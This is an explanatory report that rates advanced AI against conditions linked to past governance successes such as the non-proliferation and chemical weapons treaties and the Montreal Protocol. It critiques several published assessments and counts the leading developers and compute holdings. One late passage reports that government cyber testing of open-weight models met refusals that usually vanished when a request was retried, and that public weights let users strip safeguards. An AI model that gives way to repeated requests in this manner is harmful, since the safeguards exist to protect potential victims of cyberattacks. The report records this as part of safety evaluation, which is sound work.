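# Rating Advanced AI Against the Conditions That Made Past Technology Governance Succeed

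## The six conditions and the historical cases behind them

Technology governance is the control that governments, firms and professions exercise over how people develop, spread and use a technology. When several states govern a technology together, political scientists call the resulting rules, institutions and practices a regime. Regimes range from treaties with their own inspectors to little more than a shared habit of restraint.

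Scholars of arms control, environmental treaties and dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) have compared past regimes to find out why some held and others broke down. They have identified conditions, or features of a technology or its politics, that were associated with successful governance. Six come up repeatedly: how few actors matter, how easily parties can check each other's compliance, whether a substitute exists, whether industry gains or loses, how useful the technology is in war, and whether scientists agree about the danger. Several published assessments rate advanced AI against similar lists, in words or in numbers, and reach different conclusions.

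### What counts as success

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts arms control as successful when states actually hold back in what they develop, build, deploy or use. By this standard, a signed treaty that changes nothing has failed. An unwritten understanding can be enough, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from pursuing neutron bombs.

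Success of this kind comes in degrees. CNAS ranks the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons and the limits on nuclear proliferation among the most successful agreements, but all of them have had violators. Other agreements work for some years and then collapse when technology or politics changes. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) counts any broadly adverse outcome that follows from a breach of existing controls as a governance failure, so a regime can do well overall and still contain failures.

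A treaty may be quite effective even when states violate it. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, points out that hardly any state now claims to possess biological weapons and that scientists could not admit to working on them, which probably reduces the weapons' influence on world affairs. He concedes that nobody can say with much certainty what states would have built without the treaty. The same is true of every case. For nuclear weapons, a forecast gives a rough idea of what might have happened without a regime. President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the bomb by the 1970s, and Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had it. This suggests that the regime helped, but Kennedy may have guessed too high. Trager also records a dissenting view that sharing civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint led some states to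 build weapons they would not otherwise have built.

### The recurring cases

The earliest of the standard cases, the Baruch Plan, failed. In 1946 the United States, through its delegate Bernard Baruch, proposed that the United Nations place atomic energy under an international authority. The plan grew out of an American government study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) recounts the study's unanimous conclusion that inspection alone offered no prospect of security between rival nations. The Soviet Union refused the plan's strict monitoring and sanctions, and in 1949 it tested its own atomic bomb.

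The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, is a narrower bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power, while states that have them promise to pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that states without nuclear weapons are not secretly building them. The agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself.

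The NPT has 191 parties, but its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to close without an agreed text (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Iran is the hardest current case. Murphy reported that Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed nuclear sites since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The IAEA therefore cannot confirm that Iran has kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

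The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, and the West learned its scale only from defectors.

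The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The convention's 193 member states had to declare and destroy their stocks. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, and in 2021 the organisation suspended its rights as a member.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 addressed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, the parties had ended nearly all CFC production by 2010, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Someone still violated the ban, because in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising again, and others later traced much of the rise to eastern China.

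The last two cases are the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets. Civil society groups did much to bring about both bans, and CNAS counted both as largely successful. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

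### The six conditions

Researchers have not settled on one list of conditions. CNAS builds on two earlier lists by legal scholars. Sean Watts names six criteria, including a weapon's effectiveness, novelty and notoriety. Rebecca Crootof names eight that bear on outright bans, including whether the weapon can do something no other weapon can. Both treat effectiveness as arguably the most important. CNAS sorts its own factors by whether states want restraint (desirability) and whether they could sustain it (feasibility). The six conditions overlap with these lists, though industry interest and scientific consensus come more from environmental and research governance. The six leave out one factor that CNAS considers essential, a rule simple enough for everyone to recognise a breach, such as "no gas".

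Actor concentration is the degree to which a few states or firms hold the power to build a technology or to block it. The Cold War missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union contained complicated rules, and CNAS attributes their success partly to only two parties having to agree. *Three Strikes* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the last of the American–Russian agreements has now expired. Landmines, by contrast, are cheap and held by many armies, so a ban needs a great many members, and the absence of a few large producers from it leaves a serious gap. Concentration does not guarantee agreement. The Baruch Plan, for example, needed the consent of essentially two governments and did not get it.

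Verifiability is how reliably one party can check that another is keeping a rule. It does not always require inspectors. Under the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missiles by their own means, such as satellite images. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification clause, and CNAS suggests this may be because navies could see one another's battleships under construction. The Biological Weapons Convention is the standard example of the harm done when checking is impossible, since a programme as large as Biopreparat evaded it for years. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, governments signed that treaty even though they believed nobody could verify it, because a violation would not have threatened their survival.

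Their calm owed much to the next condition, the availability of a substitute, meaning another technology that serves the purpose of the restricted one. Where a good substitute exists, the forgone benefit, or what a party gives up by accepting the restriction, is small. The major powers could renounce biological weapons because they had hydrogen bombs, and British analysts at the time judged that biological weapons would add almost nothing to deterrence. Refrigerator makers could switch from CFCs to other gases. Nothing replaced the atomic bomb, and the states that had it kept it. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed international arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology without a ready substitute. Smaller states have accepted such limits under the NPT, but many of them could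 rely on a stronger ally's protection, which is a kind of substitute.

Industry interest is whether the firms that make or use a technology expect a rule to help or hurt them. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits, and the big chemical companies stood to sell the replacements. By contrast, American controls on encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret, lost industry support. Vermeer describes how the National Security Agency at first won academic and private support for a limited review of cryptography research. Then banks, online shops and health care came to depend on encryption while export rules still treated strong products as munitions. American software firms lost sales abroad, the earlier consensus broke down, and after a critical National Academies report in 1996 the government dropped most of the restrictions within a few years.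 The case doesn't show how much industry opposition contributed to the failure, because determined foreign users could get encryption software anyway.

Military value is the advantage a technology gives in war or deterrence, and governance tends to go better where it is low. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned states from stationing nuclear weapons in orbit when, as Emery-Xu and colleagues argue, hardly anyone thought this militarily useful. The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles held while such defences worked poorly, but the United States withdrew in 2002, after they began to look workable. CNAS warns against treating this pattern as a fixed rule. Gas gives a real advantage because it forces an enemy to fight in masks that restrict sight and breathing, yet most states have refrained from using it out of revulsion and fear of retaliation. Military value also determines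 how much checking states demand. Trager argues that the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not because governments thought chemical weapons more effective on the battlefield.

Scientific consensus means that specialists agree that a technology can cause a particular harm and agree on how it does so. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, risk management tends to work better when people understand the causal mechanism well, even for a new technology. Ozone depletion is an example, since chemists proposed the mechanism in 1974, more than a decade before the Montreal Protocol.

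Genetic engineering is a less clear example. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered microbes might cause cancer. Leading researchers voluntarily halted the experiments. In 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work should resume under specific restrictions. Nobody had shown that the danger was real, so the consensus was about how to proceed under uncertainty. Scientists did not reach that kind of agreement after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Vermeer reports that many leading researchers opposed a renewed call for a moratorium, partly because the dispute now involved ethics as well as safety, and that rules on editing human embryos still differ widely between countries.

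The evidence for these conditions comes from only a few dozen cases, and a single case often bears on several conditions. Biological weapons had low military value and a ready substitute when they were banned, but nobody could verify the ban. The Montreal Protocol had scientific evidence, substitutes and the support of leading firms. It is therefore hard to tell from these cases how much any one condition contributed, or whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

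### Frontier AI in brief

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights through a training run, in which software feeds the model vast quantities of text and other data, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly, many times over. Using the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both take compute, or processing work, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Specialised chips do this work in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another.

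Training needs far more hardware at once because it is a single large calculation. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ operations, a round figure in the range of recent frontier models, and a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip of the early 2020s. One chip would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years. Twenty thousand chips could finish in about two months, though real runs need more chips or more time because chips seldom work at full speed. Each adjustment to the model's weights starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the chips must exchange results constantly, and developers usually put them close together for that reason.

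Inference divides into small, separate jobs. Answering one user takes enough chips to hold the weights and do the arithmetic, which may mean one server or a rack of them. Serving millions of people takes many servers and can require a very large amount of compute, but the company can add the servers one at a time and put them in different countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore describe the infrastructure that houses an AI system as far more modest than the infrastructure that creates it. The weights are also a file that people can copy. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run these open-weight models without repeating the training.

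## How published assessments rate advanced AI

To judge how well advanced AI meets conditions like these, some researchers assess it against a list of factors, and others compare it with older technologies or treaties. One author has given it a numerical score, which is the only approach here that quantifies the gap between AI and past cases.

### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a journal article about military AI that condenses the CNAS report, which drew on Watts and Crootof. It keeps the report's distinction between whether states want restraint and whether they could sustain it.

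A weapon's desirability is its military value weighed against its perceived horribleness. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes needless injury, harms soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, or threatens to upset relations between states. Military value usually outweighs horribleness. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet most states have renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, which Lamberth and Scharre attribute to the unique political usefulness of nuclear weapons.

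Feasibility has four parts: how clear the rule is, whether states can obey it, whether they can check on one another, and how many states must agree. A government that wants to obey a rule can still break it because armed forces make mistakes. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German crews flew off course and bombed central London by accident. Britain then bombed Berlin, Hitler launched the Blitz, and the restraint ended.

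Lamberth and Scharre rate AI poorly on most of these factors. Many armed forces expect it to transform war, and that expectation alone may make them unwilling to give up any use of it. People disagree about what counts as AI, so "no AI" would be a much vaguer rule than "no gas". The technology is so widespread that an agreement would need many parties. Checking compliance is hard because a weapon guided by AI can look the same as one without it, and a government could install forbidden software after inspectors left.

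Lamberth and Scharre still think limits on particular uses of AI could work. States wrote rules for gas, submarines and aircraft, with varying success, without trying to ban chemistry or the internal combustion engine. States could also regulate features that outsiders can see. A treaty might ban all small armed drones, whether or not AI guides them, much as Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because it was harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Access to large amounts of compute is another possible point of control, according to Lamberth and Scharre.

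This is reasoned judgement without a scoring rule. They argue that success becomes more likely as desirability and feasibility rise, but they do not say how much horribleness would outweigh a given military advantage, or how many states are too many. Two careful readers could therefore apply the list to the same weapon and disagree. The list also omits industry's interests, a large gap for a technology that, as they note, comes mostly from private companies and research organisations.

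### Comparison with older technologies and treaties

Vermeer compared generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in the same way. For instance, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the IAEA.

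Vermeer marked each technology on four characteristics: whether it poses security or safety risks, whether it has both civilian and military uses, whether newcomers face high barriers, and whether it depends on physical things that governments can control. Nuclear technology has all four. Encryption poses risks and has both kinds of use, but it is easy for newcomers to develop and does not depend on anything physical that governments can control. Genetic engineering also poses risks and is easy for newcomers to develop. Unlike encryption, it involves physical material, such as cell cultures, and Vermeer does not count it as having both civilian and military uses.

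Vermeer does not rate AI, because he thinks its characteristics depend on how it develops. He instead describes three possible futures. If AI proves dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on controllable hardware, it will resemble nuclear technology, and an agency modelled on the IAEA might suit it. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most rule-making to private standards bodies, as they did with the Internet. If it is dangerous but easy to build, Vermeer suggests genetic engineering as a possible model and encryption as a cautionary example. Hardware would then matter a good deal, because physical material is one of the two factors that distinguish genetic engineering from encryption in his table.

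Ratings like these also depend on when they are made. Vermeer notes that his entry for genetic engineering describes policy at the time of the Asilomar meeting, and that the technology and the perceived threat have changed since. He marks the Internet as posing no security risk because few people foresaw its dangers at the start. A rating of AI made now could also become outdated.

Wasil and colleagues studied five international agreements: the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the START treaties that cut American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. For each, they recorded its purpose, its powers, how members run it, and a case in which a state broke or undermined the rules.

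They draw lessons for designing an AI agreement and do not rate AI itself. Their firmest lesson is that AI's potential strategic value will probably make effective verification a necessary foundation. The biological convention's failure to catch Biopreparat supports this, but two of their other cases complicate it. The IAEA had inspectors, but an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The inspectors then confirmed the breach, and UN sanctions followed. Russia had accepted American inspections under the New START treaty, but it stopped them in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, while promising to respect the treaty's numerical limits. So inspectors can confirm a suspicion and give other states grounds to act, but they may not be the first to notice a hidden programme, and a government can turn them away when relations worsen.

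All five are agreements that states concluded, so the set excludes failed negotiations such as the Baruch Plan. The study is therefore a better guide to how to design an AI agreement than to how likely one is.

### Eight dimensions

The harshest rating comes from *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper by a single author at a California consulting firm. Dasdan says that AI systems helped with the writing and asks specialists for criticism. Much of the paper is about why rising productivity has not brought the fifteen-hour working week that the economist John Maynard Keynes imagined in 1930. Dasdan argues that competing firms and competing AI developers are in the same trap, where each gains by pressing ahead but all would be better off if everyone held back.

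Dasdan compares AI with nuclear weapons, and with chemical and biological weapons taken together, on eight dimensions: strategic value, the separability of civilian from military use, verification, the reputational cost of having the technology, barriers to entry, substitutes, the time available, and the convergence of economic and military motives. AI rates worst on all eight. Dasdan considers its value extreme in both war and commerce, sees no substitute for it, and considers its development impossible to observe because it happens in software.

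Several entries are doubtful. Dasdan marks both chemical and biological weapons as observable because they need facilities. But Biopreparat had facilities and still stayed hidden for years, and later in the paper Dasdan cites research finding that verification failures left the biological convention largely ineffective. The nuclear column lists conventional weapons as a substitute, although the major nuclear powers have never accepted them as one. It also lists stigma as high, but Dasdan's text describes a mixture of stigma and prestige.

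In the entry on time, Dasdan credits past cases with decades of warning, counting from 1925 to 1993 for chemical weapons and from 1942 to 1968 for nuclear ones. But these intervals show how long governments took to agree on a treaty, not how much warning they had, and the first begins with the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which already banned the use of gas in war. For AI, Dasdan counts from 2012, with the rise of modern machine learning, and cites surveys that give even odds of human-level AI within roughly two decades. On those figures, the time available is not much shorter than the 26 years of the nuclear case.

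The table's eight rows also make the evidence look broader than it is, because the entries for strategic value, separability and convergence all rest largely on the same fact, that AI has both civilian and military uses. Correcting the table would narrow the gap between AI and past weapons but not close it, since no one disputes that AI has great commercial value or that software is hard to inspect.

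### The ratings side by side

Set against the six conditions, the four assessments overlap only in part.

| Assessment | Few actors | Verifiability | Substitutes | Industry interest | Military value | Scientific agreement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamberth and Scharre (military AI) | Unfavourable | Unfavourable, with possible remedies | Left out | Left out | Unfavourable | Left out | Total ban unworkable, some limits possible |
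| Vermeer (generative AI) | Depends on barriers to entry | Depends on controllable hardware | Left out | Discussed, no rating | Discussed, no rating | Unfavourable | Depends on how AI develops |
| Wasil and colleagues (advanced AI) | Left out | Essential, needs new methods | Left out | Left out | Potentially high, no rating | Left out | No rating, lessons for design |
| Dasdan (human-level AI or beyond) | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Left out | Harder than any past arms control |

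Verification is the only condition that all four assessments give weight to. Only Dasdan rates substitutes and only Vermeer rates scientific agreement, although both are prominent in explanations of the Montreal Protocol.

### Working through the Tragedy Index

Dasdan also turns the comparison into a number, the Tragedy Index. It rests on five conditions that together make up what Dasdan calls a structural tragedy:

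- There are at least two independent players, and none can solve the problem alone.
- Each player chooses between restraint (C) and pressing ahead (D), and one player's D harms the others.
- Pressing ahead is dominant, meaning that it pays better whatever the others do. In symbols, U_i(D, s) > U_i(C, s) for every s, where U_i is the payoff to player i and s stands for the choices of everyone else.
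- Every player would be better off if all chose C than if all chose D.
- Enforcement is difficult, because no authority can compel restraint or because players cannot monitor one another or make credible promises.

The first four conditions describe the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory. Racing is the dominant strategy, so any player who holds back can gain by switching, and the only stable outcome is that everyone races. Under the last condition, nobody can impose the outcome they would all prefer, so everyone keeps racing.

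Dasdan scores the intensity of each condition as 0 if absent, 10 if low (L), 100 if medium (M), 1,000 if high (H) and 10,000 if extreme (E). The index is the geometric mean of the five scores, or the fifth root of their product. If no condition is absent, the index can be calculated by hand by averaging the five exponents of ten and raising ten to the result.

AI gets ratings of H, H, E, E and E. Their exponents are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, which average 3.6, so AI's index is 10^3.6, or about 3,981. Nuclear rivalry gets L, E, H, E and H, whose exponents average 3, so its index is 10^3, or 1,000. AI's index is about four times as high.

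Dasdan describes AI's difficulty as "orders-of-magnitude greater" than that of nuclear weapons, climate change or bank runs, which all score 1,000. AI's score is four times as high, which is less than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Even a technology rated extreme on all five conditions would score 10,000, one order of magnitude above the others, so no rating of AI could have supported the phrase.

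Even the factor of four depends on treating each level as ten times as severe as the one below, a choice Dasdan admits is somewhat arbitrary. If each level were only twice as severe, the same ratings would give AI a score about 1.5 times that of nuclear rivalry. In effect, the formula averages grades from 1 to 4, and AI averages 3.6 while nuclear rivalry averages 3.0. Changing the step would not change that ranking, but the ranking depends on grades that one person assigned.

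The next table changes a few of those grades. The order of the letters is players, harm to others, dominance, joint loss and enforcement.

| Case | Ratings | Sum of exponents | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, as Dasdan rates it | H, H, E, E, E | 18 | 3,981 |
| AI, harm to others raised to extreme | H, E, E, E, E | 19 | 6,310 |
| AI, enforcement lowered to high | H, H, E, E, H | 17 | 2,512 |
| AI, enforcement high and players low | L, H, E, E, H | 15 | 1,000 |
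| Nuclear rivalry, as Dasdan rates it | L, E, H, E, H | 15 | 1,000 |

Dasdan's definitions support each change. Extreme difficulty of enforcement means that enforcement is structurally impossible, while high difficulty covers hard but possible cases such as nuclear non-proliferation. Dasdan writes that control of compute could make verification of AI partially possible, which seems to fit a high rating. A low rating for players means a few actors with stable identities, and a high one means hundreds of nations and countless firms. Dasdan counts universities and open-source communities among the players in AI, but someone who counted only the governments and companies able to train frontier models might choose low or medium, and medium would give 1,585. A higher score is just as easy to defend, because extreme harm to others includes cases where states react to a rival's suspected programme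 before it exists. A reader who sees that happening in AI would raise the score to 6,310.

Dasdan rates today's AI, as opposed to future human-level systems, at H, H, H, H, E and mistakenly gives its index as about 1,000, the same as climate change. The formula gives 1,585 for those ratings.

Dasdan's argument that everyone loses from a race raises a deeper problem for the claim that racing is the dominant strategy. Dasdan reasons that the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system, so even winning has a negative expected value. But racing is dominant only if it leaves a player better off even when all the others hold back. If winning is bad for the winner, a player whose rivals are holding back may do better by holding back too. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side will show restraint if it trusts the others to do the same.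 Dasdan partly answers this by arguing that rivals see falling behind as a certain and immediate loss, and catastrophe as a possible and distant one. The rating then depends on what governments and companies believe about the danger, and those beliefs may change.

A government may still be able to solve a problem with a high score. Bank runs score 1,000, the threshold for Dasdan's category of existential or terminal threats. Dasdan notes that deposit insurance ended the problem for insured deposits by removing depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money. A national government could offer that insurance because it had authority over the banks, and no institution has comparable authority over states.

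Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as empirical support, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite earlier international talks on weapons. This is weak evidence about AI agreements, because the two countries were already at war and no treaty between them had capped drone numbers. Dasdan offers a clearer test of the framework by accepting that a verified voluntary pause in AI development lasting at least twelve months, with the major developers taking part, would falsify it.

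### The limits of scoring from past cases

The small number of past cases is a problem that better arithmetic would not solve. Six conditions, each either met or unmet, can combine in 64 ways. Vermeer's four characteristics can combine in 16 ways, but he examines only four technologies. Most combinations therefore have no precedent, and AI's may well be one of them.

AI may also meet some conditions without meeting others that accompanied them in the past. Uranium enrichment plants are expensive, which limits how many states own them, and they leave physical traces that help inspectors. Training a frontier model is also expensive, but the work happens in software.

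Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that reciprocity was the key to compliance, because a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Larger samples like this one help, but there are far fewer independent cases of regimes that govern whole technologies.

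Raters also know how the past cases ended, which can influence their ratings. It is easy now to say which weapons had high military value, but governments at the time often guessed wrong, as Lamberth and Scharre show. The rules on gas before the First World War covered only gas in projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 and claim to be following them. Nobody yet knew how useful gas would be. In 1907 governments banned the bombing of undefended cities from the air, but they did not foresee how weak air defences would be. Any current rating of AI's military value is also a forecast.

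The raters also disagree on which cases were successes. CNAS counts the ban on biological weapons as one, while Wasil and colleagues hold that its lack of verification undermined it. Dasdan lists it among the successes to which AI compares badly, then cites its failures to argue against an AI treaty. The CNAS view allows the conclusion that states may manage without inspectors, which the view of Wasil and colleagues rules out.

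The assessments also combine their conditions in different ways. Lamberth and Scharre let strength on one condition make up for weakness on another. They say the complicated rules of the Cold War missile treaties did less harm because the treaties had only two parties and applied to building weapons in peacetime. Wasil and colleagues come closer to treating verification as indispensable. Dasdan argues that the trap exists only if all five conditions hold, so removing any one of them could be enough to escape it.

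If that last claim is right, each case should be rated by its weakest condition rather than by an average, because the condition that is easiest to remove matters most. On Dasdan's ratings, the weakest condition for AI is high and the weakest for nuclear rivalry is low, which would make AI a hundred times harder to govern. The same rule would make overgrazed common land harder to govern than nuclear rivalry, and would rate nuclear rivalry and persuading hockey players to wear helmets, another of Dasdan's cases, as equally hard. Dasdan's ten cases cannot settle which rule is better, because all were chosen as examples of failed coordination. A test would need cases that governments handled well from the start, scored on the conditions as they stood before anyone knew the outcome.

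## How many actors would have to agree

Dasdan's index rates AI furthest above nuclear rivalry on the number of players. That number depends on who is counted, and for frontier AI it ranges from two governments to everyone with a suitable computer.

### Why small groups find agreement easier

Bargaining gets harder quickly as a group grows. Two parties have one relationship to manage, seven have 21, and the 191 parties to the NPT have more than 18,000. Each party also has to monitor all the others or pay an inspector to do it.

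Incentives also change as the group grows. Suppose a country gives up 10 units by holding back, and this produces 100 units of safety, which everyone shares equally. In a group of two, the country gets back 50, so it gains by holding back even if the other side does not. In a group of twenty, it gets back only 5, so it loses by holding back. Dasdan draws on the economists Mancur Olson and Thomas Schelling for the general point that the reward for one's own restraint shrinks as the group grows, while the temptation to cheat stays the same.

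Retaliation is also simpler between two parties, because each can respond directly to the other's breach. In a large group, a member who resumes forbidden work to punish one violator also harms everyone who kept the rule, and each member may prefer to leave the punishment to others.

A rule therefore needs agreement only from the smallest sufficient group, meaning the fewest parties whose restraint would achieve its purpose even if everyone else carried on. The size of that group depends on the purpose. Slowing the arrival of more capable models would require agreement only from those able to train them, while stopping people from misusing an existing model would require it from everyone with a copy. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that rules on the earlier stages of development might be easier to enforce.

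### Counting developers, states and chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in 2025. The table gives the best score for each of seven leading developers in Epoch's data from spring 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | Released in 2026 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
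| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 20 April | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 149.9 |

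At least four companies, all American, stood within five points of the top, and at least seven companies in two countries stood within ten. The order of the leading four is uncertain because Epoch's margins of error for Meta's and OpenAI's models overlap, and it also changes. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third.

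Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch counts Google DeepMind as American, but its headquarters are in London, so Britain also has some legal authority over one of the leading developers.

Computing capacity is even more lopsided. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Chinese figure is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.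 If the rest of the estimate is right, the uncertainty about smuggling means China's share could be anywhere from about 9% to 17%.

A national total is also a poor guide to how much computing a country can gather in one place, as frontier training requires. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

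The largest owners of AI chips only partly overlap with the developers of leading models. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta both own chips and build leading models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Those four developers and their main suppliers come to eight companies, all American. The suppliers also matter because most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI, which leaves a good deal of capacity that a newcomer could in principle rent.

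On any of these counts, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments would cover all seven developers in the table and about 82% of the compute. The remaining 18% is around three million H100-equivalents, ten times what the largest data centre held in mid-2025. It is spread across many countries, but if the two governments imposed strict limits, some developers might try to concentrate it elsewhere, and the agreement would then need a few more host countries to join.

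### How stable the group is

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These figures track models rather than companies, so they may include cases in which a company overtook its own model, and they probably make the rivalry between companies look somewhat closer than it is.

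Rapid turnover in the lead could help an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a state or company that does not know whether it will win a race has reason to prefer rules that limit the race and protect the losers. Once it grows confident of winning, it will want weaker rules, or rules that keep others out. This gives the companies more reason to accept limits than the American government, because OpenAI cannot count on being ahead in two months, while the United States has been ahead since 2023.

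Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe how the group could shrink. A leader's AI might speed up the leader's research, and customers might switch to the best product, until nobody could catch up. So far leads have lasted only weeks, which is evidence against this, but people still did most of the research in that period.

The more immediate threat to keeping the group small comes from developers close behind the leaders. In Epoch AI's comparison, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, since January 2026. Public benchmarks may make the gap look smaller than it is, because developers can tune their models to them.

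The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of models on skills that matter for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of February. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025.

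AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected real network would have. The attack results are also consistent with a longer gap between open and closed models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model AISI tested, did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time. AISI warns that its findings do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

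Publishing a model's weights also permanently removes ways to control its use. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can download a copy and strip out the safeguards. AISI hardly needed to remove safeguards, because the few refusals it met usually disappeared when it tried again.

If the four leading American companies agreed not to release a dangerous capability, the agreement might be effective for only four to seven months before someone else published a similar model. The smallest group that could keep such a capability from being released includes the Chinese developers of open-weight models, and it has to act before the first release.

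### Forces that shrink the group and forces that enlarge it

The high and rising cost of frontier AI limits it to a few organisations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. By then, the leading systems had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI estimates that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than threefold growth a year. Production of leading chips is even more concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making almost all of them.

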